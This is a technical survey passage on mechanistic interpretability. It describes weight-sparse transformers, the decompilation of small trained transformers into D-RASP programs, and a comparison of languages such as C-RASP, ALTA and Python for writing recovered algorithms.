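One can also train a network with fewer connections from the start, rather than search for parts in a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most weights to be exactly zero throughout training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers trained the models to predict Python code. Then, for each of a set of simple tasks, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance on that task.

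One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that remained is small enough to describe in full:

```
is_quote = 1 at a quotation mark, otherwise 0      first MLP, one neuron
kind     = single or double                        first MLP, one neuron
answer   = kind at the position with is_quote = 1  one attention head
```

The circuit could do the task alone, and the model failed without it. Across the tasks, circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error. The comparison is fair in that both kinds of model went through the same pruning. But the pruning fixes everything outside the circuit at its average value at once, so it doesn't test every combination of parts, which Bushnaq and colleagues try to do.

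Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Increasing model size improved this trade-off, but the researchers could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

A sparse model is also a different network from the one people use. Its circuit shows one way to match quotation marks, and an ordinary model may do it differently or in several ways at once. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the model already assigns a probability of 0.119 to closing the bracket in `< u , v >` after `u`. Their account of that weaker prediction alone has 162 subcomponents.

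## Decompiling trained transformers into RASP programs

Someone had to study the circuit of a specially trained sparse model to write the three-line program for closing quotation marks. Huang and colleagues automate most of that work for small transformers trained in the usual way. Their method starts with a program that computes exactly what the network computes, written in a language from the RASP family, whose operations mirror those of a transformer. It then shortens the program until a person can read it.

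### Select, aggregate and per-position operations

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) comes from *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A RASP program takes a sequence of any length and returns another of the same length. It starts with the tokens and their indices, which count positions from 0, and builds new sequences with three kinds of operation:

- `select` compares every position with every other and gives a table of true and false values, called a selector.
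- `aggregate` averages, for each row of the selector, the values at the positions marked true.
- Per-position operations, such as adding 1, apply the same function at each position separately.

Two lines are enough to reverse a sequence:

```
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the input "hey", `length - indices - 1` is 2, 1, 0, which gives this selector:

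```
              h  e  y
position 0    F  F  T     returns y
position 1    F  T  F     returns e
position 2    T  F  F     returns h
```

If a row marks every position as true, `aggregate` returns an average over the whole sequence. For a sequence with 1 for each "a" and 0 for every other letter, this average is the fraction of letters that are "a". The computation has no loop over positions because RASP allows only operations that can run in parallel, as *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) points out.

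According to *Tracr* (2023), a select-aggregate pair roughly corresponds to an attention head and a per-position operation to an MLP. A transformer could therefore easily compute what a short RASP program describes, but a trained transformer may compute it differently. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that RASP's designers compared the attention in their programs with the attention of trained models. For reversing a sequence, the two matched only partly.

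### Networks that come with a program

Tracr is a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It encodes each comparison as an attention matrix and can turn functions with a limited set of inputs into lookup tables. Every network it produces comes with its source code, so Tracr can supply the pairs of programs and parameters that a learned decompiler needs. A forum post, *Decompiling Tracr Transformers*, suggests generating training data this way, since describing existing transformers by hand would be much harder. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) generates random RASP programs in which each operation is about as common as in handwritten ones, compiles them, and trains a model to recover the code from the weights.

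Such a model learns to reverse Tracr's compilation, but Tracr's networks differ from those trained by gradient descent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Tracr's networks use only hard attention and often have more layers than necessary.

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) train a modified transformer with gradient descent. They restrict the weights so that every variable takes one of a fixed list of values and attention makes hard selections. After training, software converts the network into a readable program. Huang and colleagues cite two later designs in this tradition, Adaptive Transformer Programs (2025) and the Discrete Transformer (2026). These networks can learn an algorithm that nobody wrote down, but like sparse models, they are not the networks people normally use.

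### An exact translation

Huang and colleagues' own dialect, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), can express an ordinary transformer because it uses softmax instead of true and false. Its two initial variables are `token` and `pos`. At each position, `token` is a list with one entry per token in the vocabulary, containing 1 for the current token and 0 for all others. `pos` does the same for positions. The operations are:

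```
s = select(q=u, k=v, op=A)       the score u[i]ᵀ·A·v[j] for positions i and j
a = aggregate(s=s1+s2, v=w)      softmax of the summed scores, then a weighted sum of w
m = element_wise_op(u, v)        any function, applied at each position
p = project(inp=u, op=B)         B·u[i], one score per possible next token
prediction = softmax(p1+p2)      probabilities for the next token
```

The matrices A and B are part of the program. When several next tokens can be correct, a sigmoid replaces the final softmax, so each token gets a separate yes-or-no prediction.

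Only layer normalisation prevents an exact translation. It divides by the spread of the vector's entries, which differs from input to input, so Huang and colleagues replace the division by multiplication with a fixed number, γ′:

```
original      (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) · γ + β
replacement   (x − mean) · γ′ + β
```

The replacement is linear, so the neighbouring matrices can absorb it. Language models fine-tuned to work without the division had already shown little loss in performance in a 2025 study.

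The rest of the translation is algebra. In the first layer, the residual stream is E·token + P·pos, and a head's score for positions i and j multiplies out into four terms:

```
(E·token[i] + P·pos[i])ᵀ · QᵀK · (E·token[j] + P·pos[j])

   =  token[i]ᵀ · (EᵀQᵀKE) · token[j]
    + token[i]ᵀ · (EᵀQᵀKP) · pos[j]
    + pos[i]ᵀ   · (PᵀQᵀKE) · token[j]
    + pos[i]ᵀ   · (PᵀQᵀKP) · pos[j]
```

Each term becomes one `select`, and each bracket is the matrix A for that line. In a task with 26 letters, the first bracket is a table with a row and a column for each letter, even if the residual stream has 256 dimensions. The entry in row "c" and column "f" is the score that an "f" receives when the current letter is "c". The weights are easier to read in this form because the rows and columns have names, which the axes of the residual stream lack. The arbitrary choice of Q and K also disappears, because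 only their product matters.

The head's weights then produce two variables, a mixture of tokens and a mixture of positions. The MLP becomes a per-position function of all the variables so far, and each variable gets a `project` line. For one layer with one head, this gives 13 lines, if we leave out the matrices and a constant bias:

```
  s1 = select(q=token, k=token)
  s2 = select(q=token, k=pos)
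  s3 = select(q=pos, k=token)
  s4 = select(q=pos, k=pos)
* a1 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=token)
  a2 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=pos)
  m  = element_wise_op(token, pos, a1, a2)
  logits1 = project(token)
  logits2 = project(pos)
* logits3 = project(a1)
  logits4 = project(a2)
  logits5 = project(m)
* prediction = softmax(logits1+logits2+logits3+logits4+logits5)
```

Huang and colleagues prove that the same construction works for any number of layers in a GPT-2-style transformer, provided that replacing layer normalisation changes nothing. The program gives the same output as the transformer on every input. At every layer, the residual stream is a fixed linear combination of the program's variables, so the translation preserves the intermediate results too.

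### How the program reaches sixteen million lines

Every variable in the exact program stands for one route through the network, such as "the token, copied by head 2 in layer 1 and then by head 4 in layer 3". With four heads, each new layer keeps every existing variable and adds four copies of it. The method also tries to give each variable its own MLP function, which doubles the number again. Each layer therefore multiplies the number of variables by ten. Selectors multiply even faster, because every head needs one for each pair of variables. Huang and colleagues' formula gives these sizes for models with four heads per layer:

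| Layers | Variables | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |

As with Aytekin's decision trees, an exact but unreadable translation exists whether or not training has produced a simple algorithm, so evidence for a simple algorithm has to come from how much of the program one can remove.

### Removing lines and naming what is left

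Huang and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each connection in the network to decide what to remove. A closed gate replaces the value passing through it with a learned constant, which carries no information because it is the same for every input and position. Training adjusts the gates to keep the output probabilities close to the original model's while leaving few connections open. Putting more weight on closing connections gives shorter but less accurate programs.

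Pruning happens in three rounds, so the software never has to write out all sixteen million lines:

1. It removes connections between whole heads, MLPs and embeddings.
2. It expands the remaining connections into separate routes and prunes those.
3. It multiplies out the attention scores and removes the `select` lines that aren't needed.

In the second round, the method also tries to split each MLP into functions of one variable, because these are easier to interpret. It has to fit new functions to do this, and some operations, such as a AND b, can't be split into a sum f(a) + g(b). If the sum is 0 whenever a or b is 0, it must also be 0 when both are 1.

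In the 13-line program above, only the three lines with asterisks survive for the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string. All four selectors disappear, so the head gives every position equal weight:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

For the string "baca", `a1` contains 0.5 for "a" and 0.25 each for "b" and "c", ignoring the markers around the string. The projection multiplies all three numbers by the same large factor, so "a" gets the highest score.

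The library primitives are simple matrices and functions with readable names. For example, `inp==out` stands for a matrix with a large number on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Other matrices select the previous position, every third position or a particular marker. For MLPs, the library includes functions such as "keep only the largest entry". The software tries the primitives in turn and accepts one if the program still agrees well enough with the model. If none fits a matrix, the software pushes the entries towards zero and whole numbers. If none fits an MLP, it shows a table of sample inputs and outputs for a person to interpret.

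### Copying a list of unique tokens

A transformer with two layers and one head per layer learned to copy a list in which no number occurs twice. Every operation in the extracted program is a library primitive. Leaving out some special treatment of markers, it looks like this:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
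prediction = softmax(project(a2) + bias)
```

The first two lines store the preceding token at each position. Suppose that the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has copied the first two numbers:

```
position    0       1       2    3    4    5     6     7
token       start   14      23   6    9    sep   14    23
a1          -       start   14   23   6    9     sep   14
```

The current token is 23. The third line finds the position where `a1` is 23, position 3, and the fourth retrieves the token there, 6, which is the correct next number. This is an induction head. No number follows the earlier 9, so once the model has copied the 9, the bias makes the program output the end marker.

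The numbers must be unique. If the list were 14, 23, 6, 23, 9, two positions would have 23 in `a1`, so the program would return an equal mixture of 6 and 9.

The program's match accuracy is 0.94, meaning it makes the same predictions as the model on 94% of inputs. Huang and colleagues also report that the program solves the task on 100% of inputs, after rounding, and that the model solves it on at least 99.1% at every range of lengths. If both are almost always right, they should agree on more than 94% of inputs, so the figures probably come from different samples or count different positions.

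### Four lines for nested brackets

Another set of tasks uses formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In the language D4, "a" opens a bracket, "b" closes one, and at most four brackets may be open at once. At each position, the model has to list every symbol that may come next, including the end marker. The extracted program has four lines:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
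new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

As before, `a1` contains the fraction of each symbol so far. The second line applies three tests to these fractions:

```
"a" may follow     if  a − b < 4 × start
"b" may follow     if  a > b
the end may follow if  a = b
```

The start marker occurs exactly once, so its fraction is 1/n after n tokens, including the marker itself. Comparing a − b with this fraction gives the number of open brackets without having to know n:

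| String so far | Fractions of start, a, b | Open brackets | May follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | a, end |
| start a b | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | a, end |
| start a a a a | 1/5, 4/5, 0 | 4 | b |
| start a a a a b | 1/6, 4/6, 1/6 | 3 | a, b |

This program recomputes the totals at every position, whereas a programmer would probably update a counter in a loop. Its tests must be more precise as the string gets longer, because one open bracket changes a − b by only about 0.007 after 150 tokens. This may be why the original model's accuracy falls slightly, to 98.3%, on strings longer than 100 tokens.

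The program treats "ab" and "ba" identically because their fractions are the same, so it would accept "ba" as complete even though "ba" closes a bracket before opening one. Huang and colleagues trained and tested the model only on valid strings, so the match accuracy of 0.99 doesn't show whether the model would make the same mistake.

Other models for nested brackets gave longer programs. The program for a maximum depth of two has nine lines and gives "a" and "b" unequal weights. The program for depth twelve has 14 lines and two MLP functions, one of which partly corrects the other's errors.

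### Which models yielded programs

All the models were small, with one, two or four layers and a residual stream of 16 to 256 dimensions. Huang and colleagues trained each model on a single task with inputs of up to about 50 tokens, then tested it on inputs of up to 150. They shifted the position numbers randomly during training so that the model would already have seen the higher positions. For each task, they kept the model that worked best on the longer inputs. They counted a decompilation as successful if at least one program reached a match accuracy of at least 0.9. An input counts as a match only if the program and the model agree on every prediction that training would have scored, so one different number in a long sorted list is a failure.

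| | Tasks | Program found |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, model works on longer inputs | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic, model fails on longer inputs | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language, model works on longer inputs | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language, model fails on longer inputs | 3 | 0 |

The three failures among the algorithmic tasks were copying lists with repeated symbols, binary addition, and deciding whether the number of ones is even. Two models that find the most frequent letter, one with one layer and the other with four, had exact programs of 56 and 16,201,616 lines. Both programs simplified to the same three lines.

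The sorting program is also short. It gives the most weight to numbers slightly larger than the current one, and an MLP then picks the entry with the highest weight. Starting from the separator, each forward pass finds the next larger number, so the model works through the list by ordinary text generation. The program works at any input length up to the model's limit, whereas a circuit diagram of the same model would apply to only one length and need separate connections to every position. *Decompiling Transformers* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues) lets readers browse the extracted programs, including longer and shorter versions for the same model.

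Repeated training gives a less tidy picture. Huang and colleagues trained ten models for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed:

| Task | Work on longer inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 |
| More common bit | 10 | 10 |
| Three interleaved bit sequences | 0 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 |
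| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 |
| Copying backwards, no repeated tokens | 8 | 9 |

Length generalization and successful decompilation are strongly but not perfectly linked. Decompilation produced no program for at least three models that worked on longer inputs, and it produced programs for at least three models that scored below 90% accuracy on the longest inputs.

Models trained on the same task often decompile to the same program. All ten models trained on the most-frequent-letter task did, even though pruning had left them with seven different sets of connections. Programs have this advantage because they don't record which head or layer carries out each step.

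In other cases, the algorithm itself differs. Huang and colleagues decompiled one model at two points while it was being trained to copy lists in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats. At step 3,300, the model added two attention scores, one for the current token and one for the token before it, so that a position matching both would score highest. Later, an MLP combined the current token and the two before it into a single variable with an entry for every possible triple. Training had replaced a simple program with a more complicated one, although performance had stayed about the same.

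### When no program comes out

A failed decompilation could mean that the network contains no short program, or that the method can't find it. Huang and colleagues favour the first explanation for models that fail on longer inputs. They argue that such models shouldn't be expected to have short programs, because earlier theoretical work had linked short RASP programs to length generalization. They describe the failed decompilations as "an interesting scientific insight about transformers".

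The researchers measured match accuracy on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so a program for a model that fails beyond 50 tokens would also have to reproduce the model's errors. This could explain why some models failed to decompile. To test this, the researchers took six models that were nearly perfect up to length 50 and decompiled them on those lengths only. Three now gave programs, but the other three still had a match accuracy near zero once layer normalisation was made linear, so the need to reproduce errors explains only some of the failures.

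The linear replacement for layer normalisation is a more serious problem, because almost every failure happened at this step. A model may need the division in layer normalisation, which turns a vector (d, −d) into (1, −1) whatever the size of d. For example, with one open bracket after n tokens, a − b is 1/n. Multiplying by a fixed number leaves this difference small in long strings, while layer normalisation can make it equally large at every length. D-RASP could express the division as a per-position function, but the translation never produces such a line.

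Huang and colleagues reply that the assumption tends to hold for exactly the models that should have short programs. They also pruned the failed models with standard layer normalisation and found that most still needed many connections. This is evidence that those models are more tangled, but the connections are between whole heads and MLPs, and the results on parameter decomposition suggest that several separate mechanisms can share the same heads.

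Their results also include five models that failed this step despite 100% accuracy at every length tested. One of the five formal languages can't be expressed in C-RASP, a related programming language based on counting, which offers an explanation for that failure. But another is D3, in which at most three brackets may be open, and changing the 4 to a 3 in the program for D4 gives a correct four-line program for D3. The model may not use that program, but it evidently uses some method that works on long inputs. Huang and colleagues accept that their method can miss a short program, but say this appears to be uncommon. Five failures among the 22 tasks on which models worked at every length is more than that suggests, though some of those five models may have no short D-RASP program.

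Training more models on D3 with different seeds and architectures would help. If some decompiled into the four-line program and others with the same accuracy still failed to decompile, researchers could compare what layer normalisation does in each.

### How much a match proves

Successful programs are well supported as descriptions of the models' behaviour. After all the steps, they match the models' outputs on 95% of inputs on average. Two of the published programs fall below the threshold once primitives replace their matrices (match accuracies of 0.80 and 0.86), but both tasks also have a program above 0.9 from another model. Different pruning runs are also mostly consistent. For 17 of 21 models, every sufficiently accurate run kept either a subset or a superset of the connections in the published program.

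The evidence that the programs describe the mechanism is weaker. Pruning replaces everything outside the program with constants trained to preserve the output. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a small set of parts could pass this kind of test but fail when some of the other parts were switched back on. Huang and colleagues call a program "causally faithful" if its match accuracy reaches 0.9, but this doesn't require its variables to respond correctly to changes. One could test this for the copying program by replacing the stored predecessor at position 3 in the original model and checking whether the model stops returning 6 after 23.

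Many of the programs also contain short lines that hide complicated functions. Library primitives replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP operations. In the program for D4, the second line performs most of the computation but is written only as `element_wise_op(a1)`. The three tests on a and b are the researchers' interpretation of a table of sample inputs. The program itself contains only the fitted function, so anyone who applies the tests to a very different input is relying on that interpretation.

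### Could this work on a language model?

Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be decompiled into a simple RASP program, because its training data covers so much, from grammar to facts about the world. But they consider it plausible that language models contain small programs for individual tasks. Real language models contain induction heads, which have the same structure as the program for copying unique tokens. Huang and colleagues leave testing this idea to future work. The current method also assumes that the model stores a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, but most recent models represent position in other ways.

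Size would be a problem even for the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. By Huang and colleagues' formula, its exact program would have about 2 × 10¹⁷ variables. Pruning in rounds avoids writing them all out, but only if the first round can remove most connections. The method can remove a connection only if it is unnecessary on every input. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, only about 2% of the parts mattered for a given token, but the parts that mattered differed from token to token. On ordinary text, the first round might therefore find little to remove. Restricting the inputs to one task, such as closing brackets, would allow more pruning, but the program would describe the model only on inputs of that kind.

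## Comparing the languages a recovered algorithm could be written in

The D-RASP program for nested brackets has four lines, but most of the computation happens inside `element_wise_op(a1)`, and the program doesn't show how that operation works. In a different language, that line could be written as three comparisons between counts. So the language affects how much a reader learns from a program, even when every version gives the same outputs. Decompilers mostly print C, which is close to what the programmer wrote, but nobody wrote a trained network's algorithm in any language, so researchers have to choose one.

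### Five tests for a target language

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. Together with the problems in earlier sections, this suggests five tests for a language:

1. Its operations match what the model does. A loop over tokens fails this test if the model reads all the tokens at once.
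2. A program in it is either exact or comes with a stated limit on its error.
3. A program for the same algorithm doesn't get longer when the model is wider or deeper.
4. Its names stand for things that a reader knows, such as "the previous token", rather than "dimension 137".
5. A reader can use a program to predict what the model will do on a new input, or after a change inside it.

These requirements can conflict. A full list of the weights is exact and uses the model's own operations, but nobody could read it. The sentence "it finds the most frequent letter" is short and clear, but it doesn't describe a method.

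### The most frequent letter in four languages

Suppose that a string contains only the letters a, b and c, and the task is to name the most frequent one. In C, a programmer would keep three counters:

```c
int count[3] = {0};
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    count[s[i] - 'a']++;
int best = 0;
for (int k = 1; k < 3; k++)
    if (count[k] > count[best]) best = k;
return 'a' + best;
```

With select and aggregate, there are no counters and no loop:

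```
everywhere = select(1, 1, ==)                true for every pair of positions
share      = aggregate(everywhere, token)    fractions of a, b and c
answer     = softmax(m · share)              m is a large number
```

A counting logic has one formula for each possible answer. Qa is true at a position that contains an a, and #[Qa] is the number of such positions so far:

```
A = (#[Qb] <= #[Qa]) ∧ (#[Qc] <= #[Qa])
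B = (#[Qa] <= #[Qb]) ∧ (#[Qc] <= #[Qb])
C = (#[Qa] <= #[Qc]) ∧ (#[Qb] <= #[Qc])
```

The fourth version is a list of rules with weights:

```
each a in the string adds 1.00 to the score for answer a
each b in the string adds 1.00 to the score for answer b
each c in the string adds 1.00 to the score for answer c
the highest score wins
```

All four give "a" for the string "baca", but they treat the tie in "abab" differently:

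| Version | Result for "abab" |
|---|---|
| C | a, because b's count isn't larger |
| Select and aggregate | a and b, each with a probability of about one half |
| Counting logic | A and B are both true |
| Weighted rules | a and b both score 2.00, and no rule breaks the tie |

The C version is probably the easiest for a programmer to read, but its running counts and its bias toward letters early in the alphabet don't correspond to anything in the attention head.

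The select-aggregate version works with fractions, as the head does, and this explains why the model's confidence depends on the string's length, which a reader would not expect from the C code. Suppose m is 1,000 and a string contains one more a than b, and no c. If the string has about 150 letters, the odds in favour of a are almost 800 to 1. If it has about 10,000, the probability of a is 52%.

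The formulas specify exactly when each answer is correct, for inputs of any length, but not how to compute the counts. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of letters. For 26 letters, there are 26 formulas with 25 comparisons each, or 650 comparisons in total.

The rules make the weights visible, which matters if training has left them slightly uneven. Suppose each b adds only 0.98. The model then gives the right answer for every string of up to 98 letters that has a single most frequent letter. But with 50 a's and 51 b's, the scores are 50 and 49.98, so the model wrongly answers "a". If the counting formulas were tested only on shorter strings, they would match this model perfectly. A D-RASP program can also record the 0.98, in the matrix of its `project` line, but the number is lost if the software replaces that matrix with `inp==out`.

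### Imperative code and networks with a loop

In a recurrent network, a `for` loop matches the computation. The network reads one token at a time and updates a hidden state h with the same functions at every step:

```
h[i] = f( h[i-1], x[i] )
y[i] = g( h[i] )
```

Researchers were already extracting a kind of program from such networks in the 1990s. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites Giles and colleagues (1992) and Omlin and Giles (1996), who grouped the hidden states and described the network as a finite-state automaton.

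Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, produced Python instead. Their method, MIPS, searches for a small network that solves a task perfectly and then looks for clusters among its hidden states. When the task is to add two binary numbers, there are four clusters, which represent two bits: the output and the carry. This turns f and g into lookup tables. MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces each table and inserts the formulas into a ready-made loop. A program of this kind could look like this:

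```
carry = 0
for a, b in digits:
    out   = (a + b + carry) % 2
    carry = (a + b + carry) > 1
```

The clusters have no labels, so MIPS tries every way of matching them with bit patterns and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

MIPS found correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues included only tasks that the network performed perfectly, so MIPS failed to find correct programs for 30 networks that worked. The loop in the successful programs comes from the network's architecture, so these results aren't evidence that a standard transformer's forward pass contains one.

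Python can still describe parts of a transformer. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) gave a language model a summary of a head's attention patterns and asked for Python programs to reproduce them from the text alone. They ranked the programs by how well they predicted the head's behaviour on new text. Fewer than 1,000 programs were enough to describe the heads of GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. On simple children's stories, the median overlap between program and head (intersection over union) was as high as 70%. When programs replaced a quarter of the heads, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by 16% in the best case.

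These are real language models, which D-RASP has not been shown to work on. But the programs compute attention patterns from the text, whereas a head computes its pattern from the residual stream. If a researcher changed an activation in an earlier layer, the head might attend to a different token, while the program's pattern would stay the same. The programs also describe only which tokens a head attends to, and a full account would need to include what the head copies from them.

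*Weights to Code* (2026) covers more of the network, but only for the Discrete Transformer, an architecture designed for extraction. It tests attention heads for two expected patterns, one of which is attention concentrated at a fixed distance from the current token. For other parts, it searches for formulas, usually with two inputs. Some heads fitted neither pattern, and although they had no effect on the final program's logic on the benchmark, unexplained heads may well matter in an ordinary transformer.

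### Array and dataflow languages

Array languages apply each operation to a whole array at once, and dataflow languages specify which values each operation needs. Both suit a forward pass, where the order of operations depends only on which values each one needs. The three lines of matrix algebra that introduced the forward pass are an exact array program for a GPT-2-style transformer, apart from the normalisation. But they are the same for every model, because the differences between models are in the matrices.

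D-RASP improves on this by replacing the axes of the residual stream with tokens and positions, so its programs don't get longer as the model gets wider. Huang and colleagues got equivalent programs for finding the most frequent letter and for finding the more common bit, although one model had 256 dimensions and the other had 16. Adding layers makes the exact program much longer, but not necessarily the pruned one.

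If the output of one MLP goes through attention into another MLP, the variable in between may still keep the model's own unlabelled dimensions. Huang and colleagues say this is possible in theory but did not happen in their experiments.

### Counting logics and C-RASP

Yang and Chiang (2024) argue in *Counting Like Transformers* that RASP assumes too much about transformers. For instance, it allows attention to compare tokens in arbitrary ways and lets a per-position operation be any computable function. So a program could collect the input in one place and do everything else in a single unexplained line.

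Yang and Chiang's alternative, C-RASP, leaves much less room for that. Its values are Booleans and whole numbers, and its operations are counting, adding, subtracting, comparing, choosing between two numbers, and combining Booleans. Their program for balanced brackets does the following:

```
open(i)   = number of "(" up to position i
close(i)  = number of ")" up to position i
bad(i)    = close(i) > open(i)
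errors(i) = number of bad positions up to position i
answer    = errors = 0 and open = close, at the last position
```

The program rejects the string ")(" because the first position is bad. The four-line D-RASP program for nested brackets also rules out ")" as the first symbol. But it would still allow the string to end after ")(", because the totals are equal by then and nothing records the earlier error. Recording it takes extra work, which is visible in C-RASP because `errors` is a count that depends on other counts and so needs a second layer.

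Yang and Chiang proved that every C-RASP program can be converted into a transformer with ordinary softmax attention and no limit on input length. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) proved that transformers with k layers, no position encodings, and rounding everywhere except inside attention can recognise exactly the languages that C-RASP can define with counts nested k deep. They also showed that each extra level of nesting lets C-RASP define more languages.

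The theorem predicts how many layers a model needs to check that a string consists of a certain number of alternating blocks, as in "aabbba". A model with k layers should be able to check k + 2 blocks but not k + 3. In experiments, one layer reached 100% accuracy on three blocks but only 22% on four, while two layers reached 100% on four. With ten layers, accuracy on twelve blocks was only 62%, so training doesn't always produce a model that does what the theorem allows.

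*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) gives examples of properties that C-RASP cannot express, even with extra operations for periodic positions and nearby tokens. These include parity (whether the number of a's is even) and whether the last letter other than e is a b. C-RASP is a restricted part of majority logic, whose basic statements have the form "this is true at more than half of the positions". The full logic can express more, including parity. Because C-RASP cannot express parity, a transformer that can handle parity only up to some length has no C-RASP counterpart that works for every length, which fits the poor results on long inputs in earlier sections.

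Expressive power alone can't settle which language to use. Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted form of D-RASP, with rounded values and no position variable, defines exactly the same functions as C-RASP. Languages with equal expressive power can also need very different lengths to express the same thing. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes a version of C-RASP with the same expressive power as a temporal logic without counting. The temporal logic needs operators nested 1,000 deep to express a run of 1,000 a's, while a counting formula can compare a count with 1,000.

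So far, people have written all the readable formulas here. When Yang and Chiang convert a formula into a transformer, they give each part of it its own pair of dimensions, so each pair has a meaning. According to Huang and colleagues, translating a trained transformer into logic usually produces one formula for each dimension of the residual stream. A model with 256 dimensions then gives at least 256 formulas per layer. Training doesn't normally give single dimensions a meaning, so a formula for dimension 137 could be correct but uninformative. The translation makes the operations familiar but doesn't find the variables.

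### Explicit rules in ALTA

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, describe a language with loops and explicit rules, along with a compiler that turns its programs into transformer weights. Every layer of the compiled transformer has the same weights, so a loop in the program corresponds to repeated layers. Their program for parity amounts to this:

```
parity = the input bit        done = true only at the first position
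repeat, at all positions at once:
    if not done and done_left:
        parity = parity XOR parity_left
        done   = true
```

The names ending in `_left` stand for values that attention fetches from the previous position. For the input 1, 0, 1, the parities are:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After one layer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After two layers | 1 | 1 | 0 |

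An input of n bits takes n − 1 repetitions. ALTA avoids C-RASP's problem with parity because the number of layers can grow with the input. The `if` is still a selection, because every position goes through the same operations.

ALTA expresses each MLP as a set of rules, such as "if `done` is false and `done_left` is true, ...". Tracr instead stores a table of all combinations of input values. A table that checks whether a five-letter string is in a list of 1,000 words would need 26⁵ entries, almost 12 million, whereas 1,000 rules are enough.

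With rules, one can also ask which parts of a program the training data covers. Shaw and colleagues prove that if removing parts of a program leaves its predictions on the training set unchanged, the compiled network has parameters that could change freely without affecting those predictions. The training data then doesn't determine what the network does on other inputs. Marking the removable rules in a program would show readers where not to trust it.

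ALTA doesn't decompile anything, however, and it can't express many trained models. Its attention either selects a position or doesn't, and it can't represent probabilities over several answers. Its support for numerical computation is also limited. A program to find the most frequent letter could average over all positions, but its rules would have to sort the resulting fractions into a fixed set of ranges, so it would treat two letters as equally frequent if their fractions fell into the same range.

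### Weighted rules and graphs with labels

Lists of weighted rules fit the way layers add to the residual stream. They suit mechanisms such as arithmetic, where many neurons each raise the scores of certain answers. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) applies the idea to features that attention computes. A skip-gram rule depends on the current token and an earlier one, regardless of what is between them. An absence rule requires that some other token does not occur. Absence rules make sense for attention because its weights add up to one, so a token that attracts attention leaves less for the others.

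Someone who reads 300 weighted rules can understand each one and still not know which answer they produce, because that depends on adding up all the weights that apply. A computer can add them easily, but then the reader is running the program rather than predicting its result. Sorting the rules by weight helps if a few large weights usually decide the answer, but helps less if hundreds of small ones do.

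An attribution graph, like the one Lindsey and colleagues used to study addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, shows which features influenced which others on one prompt. Researchers label the features in words. For "baca", such a graph might have two strong paths from the a's to the answer "a". The graph for "abcb" would be different, and neither would contain the general rule "compare the fractions". A reader has to infer that rule from several graphs, much as one would guess a program's source code from a few recorded runs.

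The labels also vary in precision. "Copies the previous token" could be written as a line of code, while "responds to formal language" leaves many cases open. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses language model agents to write such descriptions. The agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis, tests it with an intervention, and repeats these steps as needed. In an evaluation on 84 partly artificial circuits with 163 labelled components, the descriptions were useful, but none of the four language models tested was best throughout. Testing with interventions is an advantage over labelling from examples alone, although a tested sentence is still harder to apply to a new input than a formula.

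### Lines of code as a measure of readability

Huang and colleagues plot the number of lines in each program against its match accuracy. Line counts work well for comparing versions of one program, since each removed line is one less operation to understand. They can be misleading when comparing programs in different languages, or even two different D-RASP programs.

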